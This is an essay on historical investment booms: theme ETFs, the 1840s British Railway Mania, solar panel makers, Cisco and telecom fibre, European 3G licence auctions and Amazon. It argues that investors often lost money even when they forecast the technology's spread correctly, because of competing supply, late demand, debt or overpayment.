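Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, found that specialised funds lost about 30% over their first five years after adjusting for risk. The adjustment compares each fund with shares that carry similar risks, so a fund could lag by 30% and still rise in a strong market. According to CXO Advisory's summary of a 2021 draft, which covered 1,080 American share funds from 1993 to 2019, the specialised funds trailed comparable shares by 3.1% a year after fees, and the broad ones by almost nothing. A loss of 30% over five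 years is about 7% a year, so the specialised funds lagged most soon after launch.

Ben-David and colleagues found that the funds' losses came mainly from holding shares that were already overvalued when the funds opened. An early draft describes the typical holdings as shares with high past returns, a lot of media coverage and enthusiastic buyers, and the funds did poorly as the excitement faded. Fees didn't explain the losses, since a fund that charged 1% a year would lose only about five percentage points over five years. The losses also weren't explained by buyers knowingly accepting low returns for protection, as someone whose job is at risk from robots might do by buying a robotics fund that would do well just when their wages fell.

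Fund companies earn fees on the money they attract, so they have a reason to launch a fund after a theme's shares have risen, when the theme attracts the most money. Ben-David and colleagues think the companies are catering to investors who expect past gains to continue. The launch date is therefore a warning that buyers could have seen at the time. The figures are averages across many themes and don't separate the forecasts that came true from those that didn't, so they are better evidence that buyers paid too much than that their forecasts were right.

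A fund's published return can also be higher than the return its investors earned. Suppose a fund starts with $10 million and doubles in its first year. Investors notice and add $100 million, and in the second year the fund falls by 40%. The fund reports a gain of 20% over the two years, but its investors have put in $110 million and have $72 million left.

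## Railways and solar power

The industry and theme-fund averages mix forecasts that came true with forecasts that failed. Railways in 1840s Britain and solar power since about 2005 both undoubtedly spread, but many investors in them lost heavily.

### The Railway Mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by 1843 the country had about 2,000 miles of track. Good harvests and low interest rates then set off a boom known as the Railway Mania. New lines needed Parliament's approval, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, counts 805 miles approved in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The approvals up to 1848 would have given Britain almost 12,000 miles of track, and companies had built about 60% of that by 1852. In 1847 they spent £44 million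 on construction, nearly as much as the government's whole budget.

Investors in a new railway company paid a deposit of about a tenth of the share's cost and owed the rest in later instalments, known as calls. If a £20 share required a £2 deposit and investors came to value the fully paid share at £22, the subscriber's £2 had become £4. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this borrowing effect enlarged the boom and that the calls later pushed prices down.

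Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, collected weekly prices and dividends for the railways already running in 1843 and for 22 large companies in other industries. The figures below start at 1,000 in January 1843:

| | August 1845 | End of 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Established railways, share prices only | 1,717 | 734 |
| Established railways, with dividends | 1,898 | 1,067 |
| Other companies, share prices only | 1,158 | 1,126 |

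Someone who bought railway shares at the peak had lost 44% by the end of 1850, even counting dividends. But someone who bought in January 1843, before the boom, gained only 7% in eight years, while shareholders in other companies gained 57%. In 1843 railway shares cost about as much relative to their dividends as other shares did. Overpaying at the peak therefore cannot fully explain the railways' poor returns.

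The railways' profits were the larger problem. Their dividends rose from 4.4% of shareholders' paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. The average dividend-paying railway cost about 32 times its yearly dividend at the peak in share prices and about 27 times at the end of 1850. Share prices had fallen by 57%, mostly because dividends shrank and only a little because investors paid less for each pound of dividend.

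### Traffic, costs and competing lines

Promoters had to give Parliament forecasts of what each line would cost and earn. One of the worst cases in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) is the East Anglian Railway, formed when three companies merged in 1847. They had planned 87 miles of track at £8,786 a mile, with yearly revenue of £1,070 a mile, which would have returned 7.7% a year. They built 68 miles at £18,342 a mile, and as late as 1855 each mile brought in only £687 a year. Even with the planned profit margin, the company would have earned just 2.4% on its investment.

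For the boom as a whole, Odlyzko estimates that construction cost about 50% more than forecast and that revenue was 30% to 40% lower. Running costs took about half of revenue instead of 40%. The official forecasts promised a profit of about 7% a year. Applying each error to that figure separately, and then all three together, gives:

| What differed from the forecast | Yearly profit on the money spent |
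|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% |
| Running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40% | 5.8% |
| Construction cost 50% more | 4.7% |
| Revenue was 35% lower | 4.6% |
| All three | 2.5% |

High building costs and low revenue hurt railway investors about equally. Receipts at the ten largest companies did rise, by 44% between 1847 and 1850, but their track grew by 110%, so each mile earned about a third less.

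Competing lines explain much of this. The York and North Midland Railway built a branch to Harrogate at four times the estimated cost, expecting to be the only railway there. Two other companies also arrived, and revenue was £10,557 a year instead of £20,000. A shareholders' committee found in 1849 that the company's lines approved before the boom were earning over 7%, while those approved in 1846 earned less than 0.1%. Campbell's and Odlyzko's figures for the lines of 1845 are very different (0.6% and 4.15%), but both show the new lines earning less than the old ones.

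Railway promoters used a forecasting method with a flaw that only a boom would expose. They hired "traffic takers", who estimated how many people already travelled a route by stagecoach and assumed that twice as many would go by train. In the 1830s this method predicted revenue well but underestimated passenger numbers. Thirteen established railways carried 2.3 times as many passengers in 1846 as their promoters had forecast. But the passengers made shorter journeys and paid lower fares than expected, so revenue was generally close to the forecast. Promoters quoted the passenger numbers, and investors concluded that railways always earned more than forecast.

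In the 1840s, several promoters of rival lines could each count the same coach passengers in their forecasts. Odlyzko checks these forecasts by adding them up, as Damodaran later did for online advertising. In 1834, coach passengers in England and Wales travelled about 358 million miles in total. Twice that distance at two pence a mile would bring in just under £6 million a year, and Odlyzko allows another £3 million for freight. The traffic takers' forecasts added up to about £24 million. Shareholders hoping for dividends of 10% needed revenue of at least £30 million.

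The railways took in £14.4 million in 1851. Odlyzko's estimate of £9 million was too low because the method left out economic growth, just as Damodaran's check underestimated online advertising. The forecasts were still much further from the actual figure than Odlyzko's estimate was.

### What investors could have known

The overbuilding was a valuation error only if investors could have foreseen it. Odlyzko thinks they could have by mid-1846, and cites calculations that the science writer Dionysius Lardner published that October. Lardner calculated that for 9,000 miles of railway to earn what the existing lines did, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on it, and yearly passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million.

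Share prices had peaked more than a year earlier, in August 1845, and Odlyzko concedes that the case for that date is less conclusive. A buyer at the peak could hardly have known how much track Parliament would approve. *The Times* printed its list of 1,263 proposed railways in November 1845, when prices were already falling. Buyers at the end of 1846 had much less excuse, because the approvals and Lardner's sums were public by then. Yet established railways still cost slightly more relative to their dividends than other companies.

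Campbell judges investors less harshly. Railways with high prices relative to their dividends raised their dividends more over the next two years. Campbell compared railway prices with those of other companies in each of 417 weeks, and railways looked overpriced in 80 of them. They looked overpriced in none once he allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, but in 41 when he included growth up to six years ahead. He concludes that investors were short-sighted but consistent, since they valued railways as they did other companies, given what they could foresee.

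This defence is weaker than it sounds, because two years of dividends are a small part of what a share is worth. Accounting also inflated those dividends. Odlyzko describes a typical railway that had 100 miles of track and was building 200 more. Shares issued for an unfinished branch received no dividend, even if part of the branch was open. Once 250 miles were open, the railway therefore divided the profit from all 250 among the shares that had paid for only 150. If every mile earned 6% on its cost, those shareholders received 10%. The dividend would fall to 6% when the last section opened, and lower if the new lines earned less. Some shareholders' meetings approved the practice openly.

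*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) uses lists of subscribers to new railways, printed by Parliament, to test the popular explanation that naive investors were to blame. Clergymen and women, the usual examples of naive investors, provided 1.2% of the money, while merchants provided 30.7%. The largest 1% of investors put in nearly a third. Railway directors and promoters did no better than other experienced investors, so there is little sign that insiders cheated other investors.

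The lists name the first buyers but omit those who bought later on the stock exchange, perhaps at peak prices. The 1846 list also omits anyone who subscribed less than £2,000. Even if the lists are representative, they do not show that prices were reasonable. In the laboratory markets that Porter and Smith reviewed, business people produced the same bubbles as students.

Pástor and Veronesi's theory of rising risk doesn't fit the railways well. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, looked for its effects in daily share prices and found little evidence of them. The theory predicts that shares should be most volatile when their prices are lowest, which was in April 1850, but volatility peaked in 1845 and 1848. The theory also cannot explain why dividends collapsed.

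Investors in the 1840s were roughly right about how much profit British railways would earn, but wrong about when. They expected about £28 million a year by about 1850, and many wanted a 10% return. In 1846 the politician James Morrison predicted that the railways would take 20 or 30 years to earn that much, which would be a 5% return. They reached that profit in 1875.

Buyers' hopes for dividends also affected how much they were willing to pay. An investment pamphlet of 1845 advised that if money earned 4% elsewhere, a £100 share paying 10% was worth £250. This is the Gordon formula with no growth. By the same rule, a share paying the official forecast of 7% was worth £175, and one paying 2.5% was worth £62.50. Buyers who expected 10% overpaid even by the promoters' own figures, but most of their loss would have come from the mistakes in those figures. Few buyers can have paid the full £250,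 because shares in new railways cost much less relative to the companies' capital than shares in established ones.

Investors correctly predicted that railways would spread. Competing lines and building costs caused most of their losses, and people who bought near the peak lost more because share prices were high.

### Solar power beats its forecasts

At the end of 2005, the world had about 5 gigawatts of solar panels, measured by the electricity they produce in full sun. By the end of 2024 it had more than 2,000 gigawatts. A study covered by pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) examined the yearly energy outlooks that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, has published since 1993. It found that even the most ambitious scenarios vastly underestimated the growth of solar power.

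Part of the reason is how the agency built its main scenario. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each new outlook started from the latest installation figures and assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the agency's 2018 outlook projected that the world would add 90 gigawatts a year by 2035. The world added about 600 gigawatts in 2024.

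Private forecasters did little better. In 2019 the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expected solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024, but PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the industry had passed that level by 2021. The research firm BloombergNEF admitted that its forecasts had almost always been either close to the actual figure or well below it.

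An investor who expected solar power to grow faster than the official forecasts was therefore right by a wide margin. But people who paid high prices for solar companies in 2008 presumably also expected much more growth than the agency did, so an investor could make a better forecast than the agency without making a better one than the market.

### Who gained from cheap panels

Solar panels cost around $4 per watt of capacity in 2008 and about 10 cents by 2024. The price of the panels for a 100-megawatt solar farm fell from around $400 million to about $10 million. Most of the benefit went to the owners of solar farms and to people who buy electricity, and little to the companies that make panels.

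Between 2008 and 2024, the solar capacity installed worldwide each year rose about ninetyfold, but panel makers' total sales little more than doubled. The world installed between six and seven gigawatts in 2008, worth roughly $26 billion at $4 a watt. The 600 gigawatts installed in 2024 were worth about $60 billion.

Investors could have predicted some of the fall in panel prices, which had long dropped by about 20% each time the world's total capacity doubled. Capacity doubled about seven times between 2008 and 2024, which on that trend would have brought the price down to around 85 cents. An investor who forecast installations perfectly and applied this trend would still have expected revenue from panel sales in 2024 to be about eight times what it was.

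Prices fell further because new factories kept opening, many of them in China, with cheap loans and help from local governments. Panels from different makers are similar, so buyers mostly choose the cheapest. Suppose an older factory makes panels for 90 cents a watt, of which 60 cents pays for materials and labour and 30 cents for the factory itself, and sells them for $1. A rival builds a factory that can make them for 70 cents and sells them for 75. The older factory has to match that price, so it loses 15 cents a watt. But its owner keeps it running, because 75 cents still covers materials and labour and leaves 15 cents towards the cost of the factory. Both factories stay open and the price stays low until the older company runs out of credit.

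Q-Cells, a German company that was the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in April 2012. Suntech, a Chinese company that had been the world's largest maker of solar panels, defaulted on its bonds in March 2013, and its main business went into insolvency. Suntech had also signed long contracts to buy silicon when it was scarce and expensive, and the price then collapsed.

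Cheap panels helped SunEdison, an American company that mainly developed solar farms by the time it failed in April 2016. Its shareholders were right about solar power and probably right about the price of panels, but the company had borrowed too much to buy other companies and projects.

The same thing happened to Chinese makers from 2023, when panel prices roughly halved again. By 2024 the world's factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, far more than buyers wanted. Installations set a record that year, but the panel maker LONGi lost 8.6 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and Tongwei, which makes silicon, cells and panels, lost 7 billion. Both lost money again in the first half of 2025. The Chinese government then pressed companies to stop selling below cost, and silicon prices rose in the second half of the year.

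### The same fund, bought at different times

A fund that holds many solar companies removes the problem of choosing the wrong one. The Invesco Solar ETF opened on April 15, 2008, soon after a steep rise in solar shares. According to Invesco, it had lost 9.3% a year by June 30, 2025, while an index of growth shares in developed countries had gained 10% a year. A $10,000 investment at the start was worth about $1,850, compared with about $52,000 in the index.

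Solar shares then rose strongly. MyPlanIQ's *TAN* (2026) puts the fund's loss at 6.1% a year from its launch to June 18, 2026, which leaves about $3,200 of the original $10,000. YCharts' *Invesco Solar ETF (TAN)* (2026) shows that the price fell another 15% by July 24, leaving about $2,700. The rebound is weak evidence that Chinese panel makers had recovered, because in July 2025 the fund had 48% of its money in American companies and 22% in Chinese ones.

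Some of the loss was bad timing, since the financial crisis took 66% off the fund's value in its first eight and a half months. But the fund was still doing badly long after the crisis. MyPlanIQ's yearly returns show how much depended on the date of purchase:

| Bought at the end of | Sold at the end of | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2016 | −19% |
| 2012 | 2016 | +17% |
| 2016 | 2020 | +538% |
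| 2020 | 2024 | −68% |

The last row is Ben's case. Someone who bought at the end of 2020 and expected solar installations to boom lost two thirds of their money over the next four years, even though installations roughly quadrupled. The fund had gained 234% in 2020 alone. Invesco launched a similar fund in Europe in 2021, which had lost 35% by the end of February 2026 (Invesco, 2026). Theme funds often launch after a surge in the shares, as this one did.

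People who bought after a crash sometimes did very well. In the ten years to June 18, 2026, the original fund returned 12.6% a year, turning $10,000 into nearly $33,000, even though panel makers went through another round of losses in that time. But the fund lost 63% in 2011, and an investor who bought at the end of that year still had a loss five years later.

The price mattered as much for a single company. First Solar, an American panel maker, went public at $20 a share in 2006. Its shares cost over $300 in spring 2008, about $12 in mid-2012 and around $260 at the end of 2025. The company survived and grew, and investors who bought at $12 made more than twenty times their money, but those who paid $300 had still not recovered theirs.

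It is hard to say whether the buyers of 2008 made a valuation error or had bad luck. They forecast installations correctly, but panel prices fell well below the established trend. If they could not have foreseen that, at least part of their loss came from a wrong forecast of profits, as it did for railway investors. The buyers at the end of 2020 had seen Q-Cells and Suntech fail in the same way, so their mistake is harder to excuse.

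### Choosing cases with hindsight

Case histories like these can show how a correct forecast led to a loss, but not how often that happens, because people usually choose them after learning how they ended. Greenwood and colleagues studied 40 American industries whose shares had doubled. Of these, 21 then crashed and 19 did not. A writer who collected only famous busts would miss the 19 and might conclude that every boom ends in a crash.

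The same problem applies to companies. Q-Cells, Suntech and SunEdison appear in histories of solar power because they failed, but a list of companies drawn up in 2006 would also have included First Solar. The problem also applies to dates, as the fund's returns show. A fair test would set its selection rule before anyone knew the outcomes, for example by including every industry whose output grew tenfold in a decade, and then compare what investors had paid with what they got back.

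Britain's earlier railway boom is a counterexample. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares the scale of railway investment in the mid-1830s to about $2 trillion in today's American economy. The boom was wildly speculative, and share prices fell after the initial excitement. At the end of 1841, railway newspapers were full of letters from people asking whether railways could ever pay. Within a few years the lines from that boom were paying average dividends of 5% to 6%, and some paid 10%, which encouraged investors to buy again in 1845. Whether the 1830s boom looked like a failure therefore depended on whether it was judged in 1841 or 1845.

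## The internet and mobile phone boom of 1996 to 2002

The boom in internet and telephone shares left better records than the railway booms did, including quarterly accounts, analysts' forecasts and measurements of internet traffic. The Nasdaq index, which includes most large American technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by October 2002. Investors of the time were right about some things, right but early about others, and wrong about the rest:

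| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The internet will change most businesses | It did | Right |
| The world will need far more long-distance cable | Demand caught up years after the builders went bankrupt | Right but late |
| People will use the internet on their phones | This became common towards the end of the 2000s | Right but late |
| Internet traffic will keep doubling every three months or so | After 1996 it doubled about once a year | Wrong |
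| Cisco's sales will grow by more than 35% a year | They shrank in the 2002 and 2003 financial years | Wrong |
| Travellers will buy satellite phones in large numbers | Iridium, which launched the service in 1998, was bankrupt within a year | Wrong |

The forecast that mattered most to the public, faster productivity growth, came true early. According to Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025), American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly double the pace of the previous two decades. But investors could only invest in that forecast by buying companies, whose prices also depended on the forecasts that turned out late or wrong.

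### Cisco

Cisco makes the routers and switches that direct data between computers. According to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*, Cisco's sales grew by nearly 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, partly because it bought dozens of other companies. In late March 2000 its shares closed at $80.06, which valued it at more than $550 billion and made it the most valuable company in the world. One analyst expected it to be the first company worth $1 trillion.

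Cisco made a profit of 42 cents a share in the four quarters to January 2000, so buyers at the peak paid about 190 times earnings. That profit leaves out most of the cost of buying other companies. In the financial year to July 2000, Cisco earned 53 cents a share on this measure and 36 cents under standard accounting.

A buyer at $80.06 needed a share price of about $173 after ten years to earn 8% a year. At 20 times earnings, that meant a profit of $8.64 a share, more than twenty times the starting figure, so profits had to grow by 35% a year for ten years. Analysts were forecasting sales growth of about that rate for the first two. At an unchanged profit margin, yearly sales would have had to rise from $15 billion to $68 billion after five years and $309 billion after ten, which was more than any company in the world sold in 2000. Cisco (2005) reported sales of $24.8 billion for its 2005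 financial year, and Cisco (2020) reported $49.3 billion for the 2020 financial year.

Cisco nevertheless remained profitable and is still a leading maker of network equipment. The table's 2026 figures come from Cisco (2026), except the share price, which is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Systems Surges 4.2% to $118.31 in a Single Session* (2026).

| | 2000 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $18.9 billion | $63.3 billion | × 3.3 |
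| Yearly profit | $2.67 billion | $13.27 billion | × 5.0 |
| Number of shares | 7.44 billion | 3.99 billion | −46% |
| Profit per share | $0.36 | $3.33 | × 9.3 |
| Share price | $80.06 (March) | $118.31 (October) | × 1.5 |
| Earnings multiple | 222 | 36 | −84% |

Profit per share grew by almost 9% a year for 26 years. An investor who had correctly forecast this growth in 2000 would have earned about 1.5% a year from the share price.

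More than half of the growth in profit per share came from rising sales, and most of the rest came from share buybacks, which reduce the number of shares. Buybacks are an expensive way to raise profit per share when a company also pays its staff in shares. In its 2026 financial year, Cisco spent $6.1 billion buying back 76 million shares, but its average number of shares fell by only 11 million, largely because employees received new ones.

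Cisco's share price passed its old peak in December 2025, when it closed at $80.25, according to Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*. The company was still worth about $250 billion less than in 2000 because it had far fewer shares. Cisco began paying dividends in 2011 and had paid roughly $17 a share by December 2025, so a buyer at the peak who spent the dividends had gained about 21% in almost 26 years. Reinvesting them would have raised the return to roughly 2% a year. American consumer prices nearly doubled over the same period, so the buyer lost purchasing power either way. The S&P 500 with dividends multiplied an investor's money about seven times. Kailash Concepts calculated that the Cisco buyer's return to April 2022 was 0.67% a year.

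With hindsight, $80.06 was about four times what a Cisco share was worth. Discounted at 8% a year, the October 2026 share price comes to about $15 in March 2000, and the dividends add about $4. This clairvoyant value of $19 depends mostly on the October 2026 price, and the share price moves quickly. AktienCheck's *Cisco Aktienanalyse der Woche* (2026) reports a rise of 12.8% in the first week of December 2026. But even if the October 2026 price had been twice as high, the value in 2000 would have been under $35.

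Some of the loss came from a wrong forecast of sales. Telephone companies and internet firms suddenly cut their spending on equipment in late 2000, and few people had predicted when that would happen. In August 2000 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, announced that "the second Industrial Revolution is just beginning" and saw no sign of a slowdown. But the shares were also overpriced. A buyer in March 2000 could have worked out the required $309 billion with simple arithmetic. Cisco's price was 33 times sales by Kailash Concepts' reckoning, more than three times the ratio that Scott McNealy later mocked at Sun Microsystems. Even if the boom had continued smoothly for two or three more years, it would not have justified that price.

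The same company was a bargain soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) puts its market value at about $60 billion in October 2002, when the shares cost less than $9. Buyers at that price who held until October 2026 made more than thirteen times their money, or over 11% a year before dividends.

### Traffic that doubled every hundred days

Some of Cisco's customers were laying optical fibre, glass strands that carry data as light. They were encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The US Department of Commerce published the claim in a paper in April 1998, citing an estimate by the network company UUNET. *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (Odlyzko, 2010) traces it through a software company's report to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

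Andrew Odlyzko, who later studied the railways, was then a researcher at the telephone company AT&T and had measured internet traffic. In *Internet growth*, he estimated that it had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. Traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people went on quoting that rate for years.

Traffic that doubles once a year grows 16-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every hundred days grows about 25,000-fold. Odlyzko showed with simple arithmetic that the faster rate was impossible. At the end of 1994, the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months until the end of 2000 would have multiplied that by almost 17 million. Spread over 500 million users, a generous count, the traffic would have come to about 1.5 million bits a second for each user, day and night. Most people had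 modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

Even so, investors were given the claim as a reason to buy shares. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that America would run short of fibre within a few years. A shortage would have let companies such as Level 3 charge high prices.

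Capacity was growing faster than traffic. Odlyzko had exact figures for the link between the United States and the Swiss university network. Between May 1996 and February 2001, its traffic rose about 20-fold, or 88% a year, and its capacity about 100-fold, or 165% a year. When the Swiss tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic briefly grew a little faster, then returned to its usual pace. O'Dell described a similar gap at UUNET, writing by the end of 2000 that its traffic doubled each year while its capacity grew eightfold.

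Odlyzko thinks some of the confusion came from mixing up traffic and capacity. From 1998 to 2000, nearly all the statements from UUNET and its parent company, WorldCom, seem to have been about capacity. An investor who heard that a network was doubling every four months might have taken this as a sign of demand, although it meant that more competing supply was coming.

Investors could have known better. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman published their estimate in October 1998, a year and a half before the peak, and anyone could have checked the calculation about modems. But the network companies kept their traffic figures secret, so the evidence was indirect. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, also concluded that traffic had doubled only every 12 to 18 months in the late 1990s, and complained that there had been no real data since 1995. The consulting firm RHK still put growth at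 200% a year. Investors could reasonably have doubted Odlyzko's exact figure, but they had little reason to believe a rate of over 1,000% a year.

### Late demand and early debts

Fibre companies also failed to account for their competitors, as the railway promoters had. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local telephone service in America to more competition, and new companies rushed in. A consultant told Gerena, who wrote about the industry for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that every telecom company in Washington was laying fibre next to fibre that another had laid a month earlier. The mayor had to stop the digging for a time. New equipment also added to the supply by letting each strand carry far more data.

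Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They blame changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts of the market very uncertain and, as it turned out, very inaccurate. According to O'Trakoun (2025), in *Seeing Double*, the overcapacity was tremendous but short-lived, and the investment did not go to waste because demand eventually caught up. O'Trakoun compared the telecom boom with investment in artificial intelligence and found that spending on equipment had grown at a similar pace in the early years of both, but he thought it hard to know whether they would end the same way.

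Even if the cables did not go to waste, the people who paid for them did not necessarily get their money back. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, points out that many of the builders did not survive.

The damage from late demand depends on how a company is financed. Suppose a cable will be worth $200 once demand arrives, everybody expects demand in five years, and investors require a return of 10% a year. The cable is worth $124 today. If investors pay that with their own money and demand takes ten years to arrive, they still end up with $200, a return of 4.9% a year, which is less than they required but not a loss.

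Now suppose they put up only $50 and borrow the other $74 at 10%, repayable in one sum after five years. If demand arrives on time, the company repays $119 and the shareholders have $81, so they earn their 10% a year. If demand is five years late, the company owes the $119 before the cable has earned anything. With demand still five years away, the cable is worth $124 to a buyer willing to wait, which leaves the shareholders with $5. But buyers are rarely willing to wait in a slump, and if the best offer is $60, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose half of what they are owed. The new owner, who paid $60, more than triples the money in the next five years.

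In this example, the price was reasonable on the evidence available at the start, and the whole loss comes from the delay. Someone who paid $250 for the same cable would have overpaid, and would have lost money even if demand had arrived on the expected day. Many buyers of telecom shares both overpaid and misjudged when demand would arrive, so their losses are hard to divide between the two mistakes.

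Global Crossing, which had laid cables across several oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singapore company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, the lenders received most of the rest, and the old shareholders got nothing. The collapse of Iridium, a satellite phone company, was just as steep. According to Caslon, an Australian website on the industry's history, about $6 billion was invested in Iridium, and private investors later bought it for $25 million. The forecasts of demand for satellite phones had been wrong, but because the new owners had paid so little, they did not need many customers to keep the satellites in service. Iridium is still in business.

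Noam (2006) counts more than $1 trillion of telecom industry debt worldwide and a $4 trillion fall in the value of the industry's shares. Shareholders therefore lost much more than lenders, even if lenders recovered nothing, but the two figures measure different kinds of loss. A lender's loss is money that a company borrowed and spent. Much of the $4 trillion was a rise in share prices during the boom that then reversed, so only investors who bought at the top lost the full amount.

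### Paying for the mobile internet

In 2000 European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first designed to carry the internet as well as calls. Britain raised £22.5 billion from five licences in April, and Germany €50.8 billion from six in August. The economist Paul Klemperer, who helped to design the British auction, compared what governments raised that year for each inhabitant:

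| Country | Month in 2000 | Euros per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | April | 650 |
| Netherlands | July | 170 |
| Germany | August | 615 |
| Italy | October | 240 |
| Austria | November | 100 |
| Switzerland | December | 20 |

All the bidders relied on much the same forecast, that Europeans would use the internet on their phones, yet the price they paid per head of population varied more than thirtyfold between countries. The fall in technology shares during the year explains some of the difference, but Germany sold its licences a month after the Netherlands for more than three times as much per head. The number of competitors mattered more. Thirteen companies bid for Britain's five licences, while only four were left to bid for Switzerland's four.

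In Germany the companies could choose how many blocks of radio spectrum to buy, and the larger ones seem to have hoped to push out a weaker rival. After the seventh bidder left, the remaining six could have stopped and taken two blocks each. They kept bidding for days, added many billions of euros to the total price, and still ended with two blocks each.

Mobile internet came late. The first British 3G network opened in March 2003, other operators waited until 2004 or later, and most customers saw little reason to use it until phones with large screens spread at the end of the decade. Delay does more harm to a licence than to a cable, because a licence has an expiry date. Suppose a twenty-year licence earns the same amount every year once customers arrive, and investors require 10%. If customers arrive in the eighth year instead of the third, the licence is worth 46% less. The later years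 of a cable's life can make up for some of a slow start, but those of a licence may belong to somebody else. (Britain in the end let its operators keep theirs for a yearly fee.)

The write-downs began within two years. Mobilcom, one of the six German winners, had paid about €8.4 billion and gave its licence back in 2003 without a refund. Quam, a joint venture of Spain's Telefónica and Finland's Sonera, paid a similar sum, closed its German business in 2002 and lost its licence. In Britain, mmO2, the former mobile arm of BT, reported a loss of about £10 billion in 2003 after writing down its licences and other assets.

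BT's debts had reached almost £30 billion, so in 2001 it raised £5.9 billion by selling new shares to its existing shareholders, and then split off its mobile business. BT had steady income and repaid its lenders, so the losses fell on its shareholders. At the fibre companies, which had little income, lenders lost heavily too.

Klemperer has defended the auctions against people who blame them for the industry's troubles. A licence fee is a sunk cost, which a company cannot recover whatever it does next. An operator's most profitable price is therefore the same whether the licence cost €8 billion or nothing, so the fees should not have made calls more expensive. Telecom companies also lost far more market value than the licences cost, and shares fell about as much in the United States, where companies had bought no 3G licences. Klemperer thinks the fees mostly moved money from shareholders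 to taxpayers. If governments had given the licences away, the operators' shareholders would have received a valuable public asset for nothing.

Critics answer that a company deep in debt may have to cut even profitable investments because lenders refuse to finance them. Mobilcom and BT had this kind of trouble. The American comparison does suggest that the auctions did not cause the crash. But Klemperer is defending the governments' decision to hold auctions, which could have been right even if bidders paid too much, because overoptimistic bidders can make an auction good for taxpayers.

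A shared forecast that was too early explains the overpayment in the British and German auctions at least as well as the winner's curse does. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, winners lost money because their own estimates were the most optimistic. In Britain and Germany, companies bid openly over several rounds and could see when a competitor gave up, which should have made them more careful. They were also bidding when shareholders and lenders were eager to finance anything to do with the internet. Companies that lost the auctions had made similar forecasts and avoided overpaying because rivals outbid them.

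A later auction supports the view that the licences were too expensive. In 2013 Britain sold spectrum for the next generation of mobile networks and raised £2.3 billion, about a tenth of the sum in 2000. The two sales are not quite comparable, since operators in 2013 already had spectrum and needed the new frequencies less. Still, mobile data was worth much less to the operators once people were using the internet on their phones than when it was only a forecast. Much of the gain had gone to customers and to the makers of phones and apps.

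### Amazon

Amazon is the usual counterexample to the claim that investors should never pay boom prices. Its shares closed at $106.69 in December 1999 and had fallen below $6 by autumn 2001, a 94% loss that was worse than Cisco's. They did not pass the old peak until 2009. By the end of 2025, a split had turned each original share into twenty, together worth about $4,600. That was 43 times the peak price, a return of 15.6% a year over 26 years, compared with about 8% a year for the S&P 500 with dividends.

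Amazon and Cisco both started from very high prices, but they differed in size as well as in later success. Amazon was worth around $36 billion at the peak, about 22 times its sales, and was losing money. Cisco was worth fifteen times as much. If Cisco's market value grew 43 times, the company would be worth almost $24 trillion, several times the value of any company in history. Even to match the index, a Cisco share would have had to reach roughly $590 by 2026. A company that is already the most valuable in the world has little room to exceed expectations, whatever happens to its industry.

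In 1999 an investor could have picked Amazon as the leader in online retailing without much difficulty. It was already the best-known online shop, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, was *Time* magazine's person of the year that December. It was much harder to know whether leading would be worth anything. The online toy shop eToys, at one point worth more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, was bankrupt by March 2001, and the online grocer Webvan was bankrupt by that July. In June 2000 a bond analyst, Ravi Suria, warned that Amazon too could run out of cash. Amazon had borrowed several hundred million dollars by selling bonds that February, a few weeks before the market turned, and might not have been able to raise the money if it had waited until the summer.

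Investors who bought Amazon shares in 1999 because they expected online shopping to grow were right, but much of their gain came from a business they had no way to predict. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, and in 2024 that business earned more than half of the company's operating profit.

Damodaran, who was valuing internet companies at the time, says that buying Amazon seems obvious only with hindsight. It now seems clear that the internet was going to take off and that Amazon was going to win, but in 1999 "neither of those things were obvious", he said in an interview reported by excessreturnspod in *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*. He thinks that people remember selectively and persuade themselves that they would have chosen the winner. Their regret then makes them afraid of missing the next one, so they pay too much for it.

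### Are great companies worth any price?

People who think great companies are worth any price can cite Bessembinder's 2018 study of about 25,300 American companies from 1926 to 2016. Just 90 of them accounted for half of all the wealth that shares created beyond the return on short-term government debt. If so few companies matter so much, it seems foolish to miss one because its price looks high.

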